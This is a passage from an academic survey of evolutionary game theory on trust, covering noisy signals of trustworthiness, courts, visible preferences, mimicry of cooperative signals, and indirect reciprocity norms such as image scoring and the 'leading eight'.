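References and reputations can mislead, so Güth and colleagues also consider a signal that is only partly reliable. A trustworthy partner gives a good sign with probability a, and an exploiter gives a bad sign with probability b. Informed agents know how reliable the signal is. While they follow it, the same reasoning as before gives a rest point at

x = (bs − 2C)/[bs + (1 − a)(r − s)],

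p = (1 − r)/[b(1 − s) − (1 − a)(r − s)].

(The paper's last formula for this point has the two coordinates in the wrong order.) The results below are for C = 0.03 and equal accuracy for both types.

| Accuracy of the signal | Being informed pays when x is between | Trustworthy share at rest | Informed share at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.28 and 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
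| 80% | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

When the signal is less accurate, the population has fewer trustworthy agents and a larger number of informed ones. Each informed agent catches fewer exploiters, so more informed agents are needed to hold the exploiters back. Below an accuracy of about 68 per cent, the benefit of the signal doesn't make up for the payoff an agent gives up to get it, whatever the mix of agents in the population. Above that accuracy, the mix still cycles around its rest point.

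Turning away honest partners lowers the trustworthy share more than missing exploiters does, because most partners are honest and a first mover therefore has many more chances to make that mistake. The share at rest is 0.80 if informed agents recognise every honest partner but miss one exploiter in ten, and 0.74 if they catch every exploiter but turn away one honest partner in ten. Missing exploiters has the larger effect on p, which has to be 0.56 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, because a wrongly trusted exploiter gains twice what a wrongly refused honest partner loses.

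An unreliable signal also weakens the case for zealots. At 90 per cent accuracy, a rational first mover ignores good signs when fewer than 10 per cent of agents are trustworthy. If the trustworthy share starts below that level, it stays where it is or falls, however many agents receive the signal.

Often the signal is simply something the partner did earlier. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, let first movers in the same game pay to look at a few of their partner's past decisions. Their second movers do not fall into two types. Each honours trust with a probability of his own, anywhere from 0 to 1. Write μ for the population's average probability and σ² for its variance. A first mover who looks at one past decision and trusts only if it was good earns on average

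(1 − μ)s + (μ² + σ²)r,

less the price of looking. When μ = s/r, trusting everybody and trusting nobody both bring s, and looking does better only if σ² is greater than the price divided by r. With r = 0.66 and a price of 0.06, the variance has to exceed 0.091. A population in which half the agents always honour trust and half never do has a variance of 0.25, so looking is well worth the price. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.083 and looking just fails to pay. If everybody honours trust exactly half the time, a past decision contains no information about this particular partner.

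Looking at records can also maintain this variation. A second mover earns most by never honouring trust if first movers trust blindly, but if they look at one past decision, he earns most by honouring it about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, given the running example's payoffs. A population with both kinds of first mover can therefore favour different behaviour among second movers, and the resulting differences give first movers a reason to keep looking. McNamara and colleagues found that stable mixtures can arise this way, with mutation supplying further variation, but for some parameter values their simulations had not settled after ten million generations.

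### When rare types are easier to spot

So far, the cost and accuracy of information have not depended on the mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy people. Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2006), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, let both depend on how common each type is. They argue that people talk about whatever is unusual, so a lone cheat in an honest village soon becomes well known, as does the one honest dealer in a crooked trade. When both types are common, gossip helps less, and finding out about a particular person may cost too much.

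This can remove the limit on trustworthiness. Suppose a check lowers the first mover's payoff by 0.24x(1 − x). That is 0.06 at an even split, as before, but only about 0.02 when 90 per cent of agents are trustworthy. Above s/r, the benefit of a check is 0.33(1 − x), which is now larger than the loss however rare exploiters become. Below s/r, the benefit is 0.33x, which is also larger than the loss. First movers who can choose will therefore always check, and the trustworthy share will rise to 1 instead of stopping at 0.82.

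But the same idea can make the outcome depend on where the population starts. Suppose checks are free while either type makes up less than 10 per cent of the population, and otherwise cost 0.2, which is more than they are ever worth. If 92 per cent of agents are trustworthy at the start, agents check for free and the remaining exploiters disappear. If 88 per cent are, agents trust everybody without checking, and the trustworthy share falls to 50 per cent. It then declines slowly through mistakes until trustworthy agents are rare enough to be well known, at about 10 per cent. Which outcome is more realistic depends on how quickly gossip fails in actual communities as a type becomes common, which can't be worked out from the theory.

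### Courts instead of checking

First movers may not need to know their partner's type if they can get redress afterwards. Güth and Ockenfels (2000), in *Evolutionary Norm Enforcement*, ask whether courts can replace detection in large, anonymous markets. Their payoffs differ slightly from those of the standard trust game. A second mover gets 1 for keeping a contract and more than 1, for example 1.5, for breaking it. In some deals, say 10 per cent, an accident makes delivery impossible, and the court can't tell an accident from a breach. It knows only how common each is, so it has to treat all defendants alike.

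Suppose the court convicts when a breach is more likely than an accident. If x is the share of second movers who would keep a contract, breaches spoil 0.9(1 − x) of all deals and accidents spoil 0.1, so the court convicts when x is below 0.89. In that range, second movers gain nothing by breaking a contract as long as the compensation is at least 0.5, and x rises. Above 0.89 the court dismisses every case, cheating becomes profitable again, and x falls. The stable share is therefore 0.89. Courts face a version of the problem that limits checking, because as more second movers keep their contracts, a spoiled deal is more likely to be an accident.

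The stable share depends on the court's standard of proof. It drops to 0.56 if the court requires 80 per cent certainty of a breach, and rises to 0.97 if 20 per cent is enough. Even if everybody cheats, one failed deal in ten is an accident, so a court that requires 90 per cent certainty never convicts, and trustworthiness disappears. A court that always convicts gets everybody to keep their contracts, but it also punishes people whose deals failed by accident.

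Under these all-or-nothing rules, raising compensation above 0.5 has no effect. It does have an effect if the court convicts with a probability equal to the chance that a breach occurred. The stable share is then 0.78 with compensation of 0.75, and 0.89 with compensation of 1. If compensation is below about 0.56, nobody remains trustworthy. Very high compensation might discourage second movers from signing contracts at all, but if accidents occur in 10 per cent of deals, this is a concern only when compensation exceeds 9.

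These shares count everybody who would keep a contract, for any reason. As long as the court convicts agents who break contracts, those without a conscience also keep theirs and earn just as much as those with one. Güth and Ockenfels warn that the law may then crowd out trustworthiness by replacing inner commitment with outside incentives. This matters most for promises that are too expensive to enforce.

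They also assume that the court is honest. Brennan and colleagues drop that assumption and draw judges at random from the same population as the traders. They use the standard trust game. Suppose going to court costs each side 0.1. An honest judge gives the victim the 0.66 she was promised and makes the exploiter pay for this and for both sides' court costs. A dishonest judge leaves the exploiter with his gain and takes another 0.1 from each side. Victims then gain by suing if at least 23 per cent of the population is honest, and exploiters do better to honour trust than to face a suit if at least 21 per cent is. Above 23 per cent, everybody trusts, everybody honours trust, and nobody goes to court. The average payoff is 0.66, compared with 0.60 at the rest point with paid information, where informed agents pay for their knowledge in every deal.

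Badly designed courts can do harm. Suppose suing is free, dishonest judges take nothing for themselves, and 40 per cent of the population is honest. Without courts, nobody would trust a stranger, so honest people and exploiters would earn the same. With courts, a first mover expects 0.42 from trusting and 0.33 from not trusting, because an honest judge may restore her loss. She therefore trusts, but an exploiter expects 0.74 from cheating and being sued, compared with 0.66 from not cheating. Exploiters now earn more than honest people, so the honest share falls. The same thing happens when the honest share is anywhere between 29 and 50 per cent. Somewhat higher legal costs would prevent it, because the loser has to pay them.

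Even a well-designed court only preserves the honesty already present in the population. When everybody honours trust, honest and dishonest people earn the same, so x changes only through mistakes. An accidental breach may come before a dishonest judge, who profits from it, so mistakes slowly favour the dishonest. Paying judges a fixed salary removes that advantage but does not make honest people more common. Brennan and colleagues conclude that increasing honesty requires costly detection, and that courts are mainly useful for slowing the loss of existing trustworthiness. If too few people are honest to begin with, victims do not sue and the courts have no effect.

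Insurance for cheated buyers may do worse than courts. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Buyer Insurance and Seller Reputation* (Mengel, Ockenfels and Güth, 2006) models markets such as eBay, which have both buyer insurance and feedback on sellers. They find that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the insurance crowds out both trust and trustworthiness, and the gains from trade depend on the cost of giving reliable feedback.

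## Which preferences are stable, and the problem of imitators

In the trust game, the second mover has only two possible actions, so every possible conscience reduces to one of two types. In other games, people may care about a partner's welfare, revenge or coming out ahead, and each can lead to different behaviour. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let any preference over the outcomes of a game appear in a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. They found that the outcomes that last depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences before they act.

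### Seen and unseen preferences

A preference affects its holder's material payoff by changing what he does and, if others can see it, how they respond. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, mention a firm whose manager's contract rewards sales as well as profits. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers care only about profit, each produces 4 and each firm earns 16. Now suppose one manager values every unit sold at an extra 3. If his rival knows this, she cuts her output to 3, he produces 6, and his firm earns 18, a gain of 2. If she doesn't know, she stays at 4, he produces 5.5, and his firm earns 13.75, which is 2.25 less than if he cared only about profit.

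When preferences are hidden, partners respond only to what they expect from an average member of the population. A preference then affects only its holder's own choice, and the choice that earns most is the one a selfish agent would make. Dekel and colleagues accordingly find that every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and that every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing her choice alone, is stable. In the donation game, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome.

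*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reports the common conclusion that random meeting and hidden types favour selfish preferences only weakly. An agent who would like to help, but never expects help in return, refuses just as a selfish agent does and earns the same, so agents need not all end up selfish.

When preferences are visible, by contrast, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that two players who act alike could not both do better by acting alike in some other way. To see why, suppose that both managers in the example value sales. Each firm produces 5 and earns only 10, so visible preferences have left both worse off than plain profit-seekers would be. Now a few newcomers arrive who produce 5 against such firms and 3 when they recognise one another. They earn 10 in most encounters, like everyone else, but 18 when they meet each other, so they spread.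 Newcomers of this kind can invade any inefficient outcome.

The argument requires a wide range of possible preferences. If managers can differ only in how much they value sales, no manager would hold back when dealing with his own kind. In models with a narrower range of preferences, evolution can therefore favour less attractive traits. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) applies a general method for such problems to the emergence of overconfidence.

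### Seeing a partner's preferences some of the time

Ao and Wu describe a type suited to the donation game, the conditional cooperator, who gets an extra benefit g from mutual help. She helps if she thinks the probability that her partner will help is above c/g, which is one half when c = 1 and g = 2. If types are visible, conditional cooperators help each other and refuse selfish agents. Conditional cooperators then earn 2x on average, where x is their share of the population, and selfish agents earn 0. If types are hidden and x is below one half, conditional cooperators refuse everybody, so their wish to cooperate has no effect on anyone.

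Now suppose that partners can tell each other's type in a share λ of encounters. Write D for the conditional cooperators' advantage, and assume that they help strangers when x is above one half. Then

D = 2λx when x is below one half,

D = 2λx − (1 − λ) when x is above one half.

The first line is positive for any λ above zero, so a population of refusers is no longer stable. More generally, Dekel and colleagues found that a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences may be enough to destabilize an inefficient equilibrium.

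A complete takeover requires much more. When nearly everybody is a conditional cooperator, the second line is positive only if λ is above one third (in general, only if λb exceeds c). At λ = 0.4, conditional cooperators take over if they start with more than 75 per cent of the population, and otherwise end up at 50 per cent. At λ = 0.6, they take over from any starting share. In the trust game, the starting share made no difference when first movers made no mistakes, because exploiters also trust a partner they know to be honest. In this game, only cooperators help cooperators, so the benefit of recognition grows with their share of the population.

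Dekel and colleagues assume that an agent who sees anything sees the partner's preferences perfectly. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable again, no matter how often the signal arrives. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents are conditional cooperators and everybody gets a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. A partner who looks cooperative is so with probability 0.015, far below one half, so nobody helps. Even a signal that is right 95 per cent of the time raises this only to 0.16, so rare cooperators can benefit more from a perfect signal that arrives occasionally than from a noisy one that always arrives.

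### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but drop the assumption that agents meet at random. They measure assortment by a number σ, defined for a population of residents with a very small share of newcomers. It is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a newcomer meets a resident. σ is 0 if everybody meets at random and 1 if agents meet only their own type. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, however few newcomers there are.

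The stable preference turns out to depend on this number alone. With w(A, B) again for the material payoff from playing A against B, it is

u(A, B) = (1 − σ)w(A, B) + σw(A, A).

The first term is the agent's own payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. Alger and Weibull call people with these preferences *homo moralis* and the weight on the second term the degree of morality. An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, while one with a weight of 1 follows Immanuel Kant's rule to act only on principles one could want everybody to follow.

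The reason the weight has to equal σ is short. Suppose residents play A and a few newcomers play B. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so she earns

(1 − σ)w(B, A) + σw(B, B).

This is the utility a resident would get from playing B against A. The residents chose A because it gives them the highest utility, so if A is their only best choice, newcomers who act differently must earn less. Newcomers with other preferences who play A earn the same as residents and can stay. Conversely, Alger and Weibull show that if every kind of preference can arise, some newcomer can displace a population whose one settled way of acting differs from this type's.

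In the donation game, suppose the partner helps with probability h. If the agent helps, her payoff is hb − c, and if everyone helped it would be b − c, so her utility is (1 − σ)(hb − c) + σ(b − c). If she refuses, her utility is (1 − σ)hb, because her payoff would be zero if everyone refused. The difference is σb − c, whatever h is, so she helps when σb exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, σ must be above one third. William Hamilton's rule for help among relatives has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of σ.

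The switch from refusing to helping is sudden here because helping costs c whatever the partner does. Alger and Weibull also work out a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. The stable type in that game always defects when σ is at most 0.25 and always cooperates when σ is at least 0.67. Between those values it randomizes, cooperating two thirds of the time at σ = 0.5.

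Assortment can come from family, geography or people's tendency to deal with others like themselves. If each child takes its values from one parent at random, a child with rare values almost always has only one parent who holds them, and a sibling shares them half the time. So σ is 0.5 for siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. Alger and Weibull's other example is a business school where new ethics teaching influences 40 of the 100 students in one graduating class. If graduates choose a classmate as business partner half the time, the probability that an influenced graduate's partner is also influenced is 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

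The stable degree of morality also depends on whether partners know which class the other came from. If they do, it is 39/99, or about 0.39, between classmates and zero between graduates of different classes.

| Partners | σ | σb − c | Does the stable type help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| Graduates who do not know each other's class | 0.20 | −0.41 | No |
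| Classmates who know that they are | 0.39 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Graduates who know that their classes differ | 0 | −1 | No |

In this example, a visible group label leads members to help each other when they otherwise would not, even though it contains no information about anyone's conscience. This also explains why the same person might be generous at home and tough in the market.

The moral type differs from an altruist, who puts a weight on her partner's payoff. In the donation game the two behave alike if the weights are equal, because an altruist with weight σ also helps when σb exceeds c. They behave differently in a game that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull. Two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the one who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everybody chooses the first action, a selfish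 visitor chooses the second, and so does a full altruist. The visitor then gets 1 and the native gets 2. A full Kantian visitor does what would be best if everyone did the same, which is to toss a coin. On average she gets 0.5 and the native gets 1, so the natives would rather meet the selfish visitor.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central theorem of *Homo Moralis* and a way to repair it. The repaired theorem also fails if players may randomise or may settle on different actions from each other. If players may randomise, any stable preference leads them to behave like ordinary altruists. This matters for games like Rubinstein's, but much less for the donation game, where altruists and agents with *Homo moralis* preferences use the same rule.

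Whether assortment favours help also depends on where the assortment comes from. If offspring stay near their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives, which favours help. But neighbours also compete for the same places, so a helper's extra success comes partly at her relatives' expense. Taylor (1992) and Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin (1992) showed that the two effects cancel if competition is as local as help, and helping then fails to evolve however large b is. Alger and Weibull's types avoid this problem because they compete with the whole population.

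### Conscience as a visible commitment

Alger and Weibull's agents never learn anything about one another. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, instead assumes that people involuntarily reveal their feelings. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush helps in business that depends on trust. Frank studies situations in which people would gain by committing themselves to something they will later not want to do. A conscience commits them if it is hard to suppress and others can detect it.

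Such signs are imperfect, and for this reason honest and dishonest people can coexist in a stable mix. The trust game gives a simple version. Let every second mover show some sign of honesty with a strength z between 0 and 1. Among honest people the frequency of a sign is proportional to z, so strong signs are common. Among dishonest people it is proportional to 1 − z. With s = 0.33 and r = 0.66, a first mover trusts a partner who is more likely to be honest than not. If x is the honest share, this means she trusts when z is above 1 − x. She then trusts a fraction 1 − (1 − x)² of honest partners and x² of dishonest ones, and the honest type's advantage is

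D = 0.33[1 − (1 − x)²] − 0.67x² = x(0.66 − x).

The honest share therefore rises when it is below 66 per cent and falls when it is above. If 20 per cent are honest, first movers are choosy, and they trust 36 per cent of honest partners but only 4 per cent of cheats. If 90 per cent are honest, first movers accept very weak signs of honesty and trust 81 per cent of cheats. Nobody pays for information in this example, so cheats survive only because first movers sensibly become less choosy when most people are honest.

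Honest people can also spread here from a tiny share of the population. They could not do so when signs came in only two strengths and first movers knew that the signs might be wrong. The strongest signs hardly ever come from cheats, so even if only 1 per cent of people are honest, a first mover can trust somebody with a sign above 0.99.

A commitment of this sort can work even when people can't choose their partners, because it changes how existing partners behave. It can also benefit one person at another's expense. In a bargaining game like the one Güth and Yaari studied, suppose one person proposes how to split 10 dollars and a second can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who will accept any offer may get 1 dollar. If the proposer knows that the responder would angrily reject less than 4, he offers 4. The responder's anger gains him 3 dollars at the proposer's expense,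 but if the proposer doesn't know about it, both may get nothing. Commitment can therefore explain spite and revenge as well as honesty, which supports it as an account of human nature but also means it may not always serve the common good.

### Secret handshakes and their imitators

All of this assumes that anyone who shows the sign of a conscience has one. Ao and Wu note that Frank recognized the danger that selfish people might copy the sign. The problem is easiest to see in a population of refusers playing the donation game. Robson (1990) studied a few newcomers who share a signal, a "secret handshake", and cooperate only with those who give it. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, each earns 0.02 on average while the refusers earn 0. They spread because the handshake lets them cooperate with each other without being exploited by refusers.

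Some agents may learn the handshake but refuse to help. Let a be the share of genuine handshakers and m the share of these mimics. A genuine handshaker receives 3 from other genuine handshakers but loses 1 by helping anyone who gives the signal, so her payoff is 3a − (a + m) = 2a − m. A mimic's payoff is 3a, which is always higher by a + m. With 30 per cent genuine handshakers and 10 per cent mimics, the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.9. With 10 per cent and 40 per cent, they are −0.2 and 0.3, and genuine handshakers do worse than refusers who never learned the signal.

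The handshake works better when nobody gains from breaking the agreement behind it. Suppose everyone drives an inefficient kind of vehicle because repair shops stock parts only for that kind. If a group uses a signal to agree on a better kind, impostors don't threaten it, because someone who gives the signal and then uses the old kind only hurts himself. A signal can move a population from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it cannot by itself sustain an outcome that each person would gain by leaving.

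Samuelson (2001) objected that the indirect evolutionary approach depends too much on visible preferences, and that a model should itself explain whether others can see them. According to Ao and Wu, Robson and Samuelson (2011) extend this objection by arguing that once signals evolve too, a successful signal attracts mimics, who make it less informative. Cooperators may then find a new signal that the mimics have not learned, and the cycle repeats. Cooperation in such a population may never disappear for good, but no particular signal of trustworthiness stays reliable for long.

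This objection is serious for Frank's blush, which is useful only while cheats can't control their faces. Each cheat who learns to do so gains more from it than an honest person gains from blushing. If both types came to show the same signs, observers could no longer tell them apart. In the running example, the honest share would then fall from 66 to 50 per cent, and mistakes would later reduce it further.

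### Making deception expensive

A costly signal may deter mimics. In Hopkins's (2014) model, as Ao and Wu describe it, altruistic behaviour is itself the costly signal and brings the altruist better partners. But cost alone is not enough if the signal costs both types the same and is good for only one deal. In the trust game, a first mover's trust is worth r − s = 0.33 to a trustworthy partner and 1 − s = 0.67 to an exploiter, so any cost high enough to deter the exploiter is more than the trustworthy agent can earn back.

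The signal can work if a trustworthy agent benefits from it for longer than a cheat does. Suppose sending it reduces an agent's payoff by 0.7, a cheat loses his partner after cheating once, and an honest agent keeps hers for three deals. Before subtracting the 0.7, the cheat gains 0.67 and the honest agent gains 0.99, so only the honest agent comes out ahead. However, an exploiter who knows that the third deal is the last can honour the first two and then cheat, gaining 1.33 in total. The signal therefore deters agents who cheat immediately more easily than those who wait.

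Another solution is to tie the signal to the behaviour it indicates. In Ao and Wu's example, an AI agent has visible rules that prevent it from defecting, so a selfish user can imitate it only by accepting the same rules.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2014) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each agent has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty, and in this early version of the model an agent can completely deceive anyone at a lower level about what it wants and intends to do. A pure outcome, in which nobody randomises, is then stable essentially only if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Mutual help in the donation game is efficient but not a Nash equilibrium, so it is not stable. In some outcomes that are not pure, agents with different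 deceptive abilities coexist.

In the published version, Heller and Mohlin (2019), cleverer agents deceive less clever ones in only some of their encounters. In the others, the partners see each other's preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, as in the model of Dekel and colleagues. Under further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

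In the donation game, a deceiver who accepts help and gives none saves the cost of helping, c = 1. Suppose the extra sophistication costs him 0.3 per encounter and deception succeeds one time in five. In the other encounters, he has to cooperate to get any help. His average gain is then 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 cost, so he dies out. The effective cost per successful deception is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1. If deception succeeds half the time, the effective cost drops to 0.6, and deceivers invade.

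This seems the most useful answer to the mimicry problem because it doesn't require an unfakeable sign, only that faking fail often enough not to be worthwhile. The theory's weakness is that it takes the effort and success rate of deception as given. In Robson and Samuelson's cycle, mimics get better at copying an old signal, so a population that is safe when deception succeeds 20 per cent of the time may soon become unsafe.

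### What a record of past acts can supply

A reputation cannot meet the strictest of these requirements, because it shows an agent's acts but not his preferences. Under full visibility, as Dekel and colleagues define it, a partner knows what an agent wants, including how he would respond in situations he has never faced. Reputations play no role in Alger and Weibull's model, because its agents neither observe types nor choose whom they meet. Reputations could affect σ only if people used them to sort themselves.

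Frank's requirement is easier to meet, because he needs only a sign that differs between types often enough. Suppose 1 per cent of agents always help and the rest help half the time. After six good acts in a row, the probability that an agent always helps is 0.39, and after seven it is 0.56. Seven acts are therefore enough to persuade a conditional cooperator with g = 2, even though consistent helpers are rare. A long record can come close to the occasional certainty that rare cooperators need.

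The calculation fails if selfish agents help whenever somebody is watching. But a mimic who helps seven times to build a good record gives up 7 units of payoff, and refusing once afterwards saves him only 1. Shared records also make deception harder, because his next partner may have read about his last victim. He does better if the next deal is ten times as large, because refusing then saves him 10, more than he gave up to build the record.

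Records can also make honest agents look selfish. If only 20 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators and types are visible, a conditional cooperator refuses the four out of five partners who are selfish. A list of her acts alone shows mostly refusals, so someone who does not know whom she refused could easily mistake her for a selfish agent.

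## How acts become reputations, and how cooperation erodes

Whether a record of refusals harms a conditional cooperator depends on the judging rule (called a social norm in the literature), which turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation. Agents in this part of the theory have no conscience that others could detect. They play the donation game with partners they will almost certainly never meet again, so a donor can't expect the recipient to help her later. Any help she gets in return comes from third parties who know what she did, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

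### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a judging rule that ignores circumstances. An agent's image score starts at zero, rises by one each time the agent helps and falls by one each time it refuses. Each agent inherits a threshold and helps only partners whose score is at least that high. In one simulation, 100 agents played with b = 1 and c = 0.1, had 2.5 encounters each on average, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every agent had a threshold of zero, so agents helped newcomers and any partner that had helped at least as often as it had refused.

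In a simpler version that can be solved on paper, a reputation is either good or bad and depends only on the agent's last act as a donor. A discriminator helps partners with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones. It sees a partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes the reputation is good. Nowak and Sigmund show that selection favours this generosity towards unknown partners wherever indirect reciprocity works.

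Suppose everybody is a discriminator in good standing, and one agent considers refusing to help. Refusing saves her c, but she is then in bad standing until her next turn as donor. In each round she is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so the expected number of times she will need help before that turn is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1. On that occasion, her partner sees her bad reputation with probability q and refuses, which costs her b. Helping therefore pays if

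qb > c.

In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, q must exceed one third. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same condition, γqb > c, for agents that learn by reinforcement, where γ is the weight on future rewards.

The sum above assumes the game goes on indefinitely. If it may stop after any round, the average number of rounds has to exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c). This threshold is 2 rounds if agents see every reputation, 5 if they see half of them, and 11 if they see 40 per cent.

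Discriminators must also be common, because only they punish a refusal. If they make up a share d of the population and the game is long, a player gains by helping only when qdb exceeds c. With q = 1, d has to be above one third, and with q = 0.5 it has to be above two thirds. A few discriminators among defectors therefore cannot spread unless chance first makes them more numerous.

Large groups make both conditions harder to meet. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents observed each act. Strategies that help newcomers made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

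### The price of refusing a bad partner

The derivation of qb > c does not depend on who the partner was. As Geng and colleagues put it, image scoring cannot distinguish punishment from exploitation. A discriminator who refuses a known cheat gets the same bad reputation as someone who refuses a reliable cooperator. With q = 1, refusing the cheat saves her 1, but she can expect to lose 3, so she would do better to help him.

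Nowak and Sigmund tested agents that also track their own score and help anybody when it is low. These agents helped in 70 per cent of encounters when everyone knew all the scores. But agents trying to raise their own score will help defectors too, and unconditional defection became the most common single strategy.

Mistakes turn this weakness into a selective disadvantage. Suppose an intended act of help fails with probability ε, and everybody is a discriminator. Write g for the share in good standing. A discriminator ends up in good standing if she intends to help and succeeds, so

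g = (1 − ε)(1 − q + qg).

Agents help less when they can see more reputations. With ε = 0.05, g is 0.90 when agents see half of all reputations, 0.66 when they see 90 per cent, and zero when they see all of them. This happens because one failed act leads to a refusal, which puts the refuser in bad standing, so her next partner refuses her in turn.

An unconditional cooperator in this population is in good standing 95 per cent of the time. At q = 0.5, her extra help lowers her payoff by 0.045 per turn as donor and raises it by 0.064 per turn as recipient, so she earns about 0.02 more than a discriminator. In general, unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators when (1 − ε)qb exceeds c, which is also the condition for discriminators to earn more than defectors. So if reputations are visible enough to keep defectors out, a discriminator would earn more by helping unconditionally.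 *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with finding that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

The exception is when helping and refusing give the same payoff. Suppose q = 1 and observers pardon two in three refusals at random. A refusal then loses an agent 1 on average, exactly what it saves her, so every agent earns 2 however often she helps. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) fully describe which rules are stable when everybody shares the same opinions. These include rules they call equalizers, such as Generous Scoring, which give every newcomer the same payoff. Since newcomers do neither better nor worse against an equalizer, the population can drift.

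### Excusing a justified refusal

The obvious remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in 1986, under which an agent loses good standing only by refusing someone who has it. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched a much larger set of rules, in which observers can consider the act, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. These produce eight possible situations. A judging rule assigns a good or bad reputation in each, so there are 256 judging rules. Donors can base their choice on their own reputation and the recipient's, which gives 16 rules of action. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight maintain cooperation against invaders and are known as the "leading eight". Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) number them L1 to L8 in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*.

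L2, known as consistent standing, works like this:

| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | New standing if she helps | New standing if she refuses | What a follower of L2 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |

In every row, exactly one act leads to good standing, and a follower of L2 chooses it. She can refuse to help a cheat without harming her reputation. If she loses her good standing by accident, she regains it by helping whoever she meets next.

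All eight rules are the same for recipients in good standing, and all of them allow a good donor to refuse a bad partner. They differ on whether the donor may also help, and on whether helping and refusing are each judged good when both parties are in bad standing. These three yes-or-no questions produce the eight rules. Stern judging (L6) differs from the table only in the last row, where the donor has to refuse. Under simple standing (L3), a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing a good partner.

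Discriminators now do better than unconditional cooperators. When a discriminator meets a bad partner, she refuses to help and keeps her good name, whereas an unconditional cooperator helps and loses 1. The cooperator also loses her reputation, worth another 3 to her, under consistent standing or stern judging, but keeps it under simple standing. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (the 2016 analysis) covers a rule called staying, L7, under which a donor's reputation does not change when she meets a bad partner. Discriminators also earn more than unconditional cooperators under this rule, and they are stable if errors are rare enough.

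Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, extend the theory to observers who judge with some randomness and to rules that also change the recipient's reputation. They describe the original eight rules as fully cooperative and stable against other rules if all information is public.

### Drift towards unconditional help

When nobody is in bad standing, discriminators refuse nobody, so they behave exactly like unconditional cooperators and both strategies earn b − c = 2. Selection favors neither, whatever the judging rule, and their shares of the population change by neutral drift.

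If one defector appears in a population of 100 where agents see every reputation and the game is long, discriminators refuse to help it after it first refuses to help another agent. It then gets help only from unconditional cooperators.

| Discriminators | Unconditional cooperators | A rare defector earns | Everybody else earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 30 | 70 | 2.1 | 2 |
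| 10 | 90 | 2.7 | 2 |

The defector wins when fewer than a third of the agents discriminate. Starting from 60 discriminators, chance alone typically moves the number by about five per generation, as often down as up. If no mutations interfere, the probability that it falls to 33 before it reaches 100 is 40/67, or about 60 per cent. If agents see only half of all reputations, a defector earns 2.1 among 60 discriminators, so the population is vulnerable even before any drift.

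In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, one offspring in a thousand got a random strategy. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators gradually replaced the discriminators, and defectors then returned. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional cooperators from the set of possible strategies, cooperation lasted much longer. Checking declines in the trust game because it lowers the checker's payoff, whereas discriminating doesn't lower payoffs here but still declines because it brings no benefit in a cooperative population.

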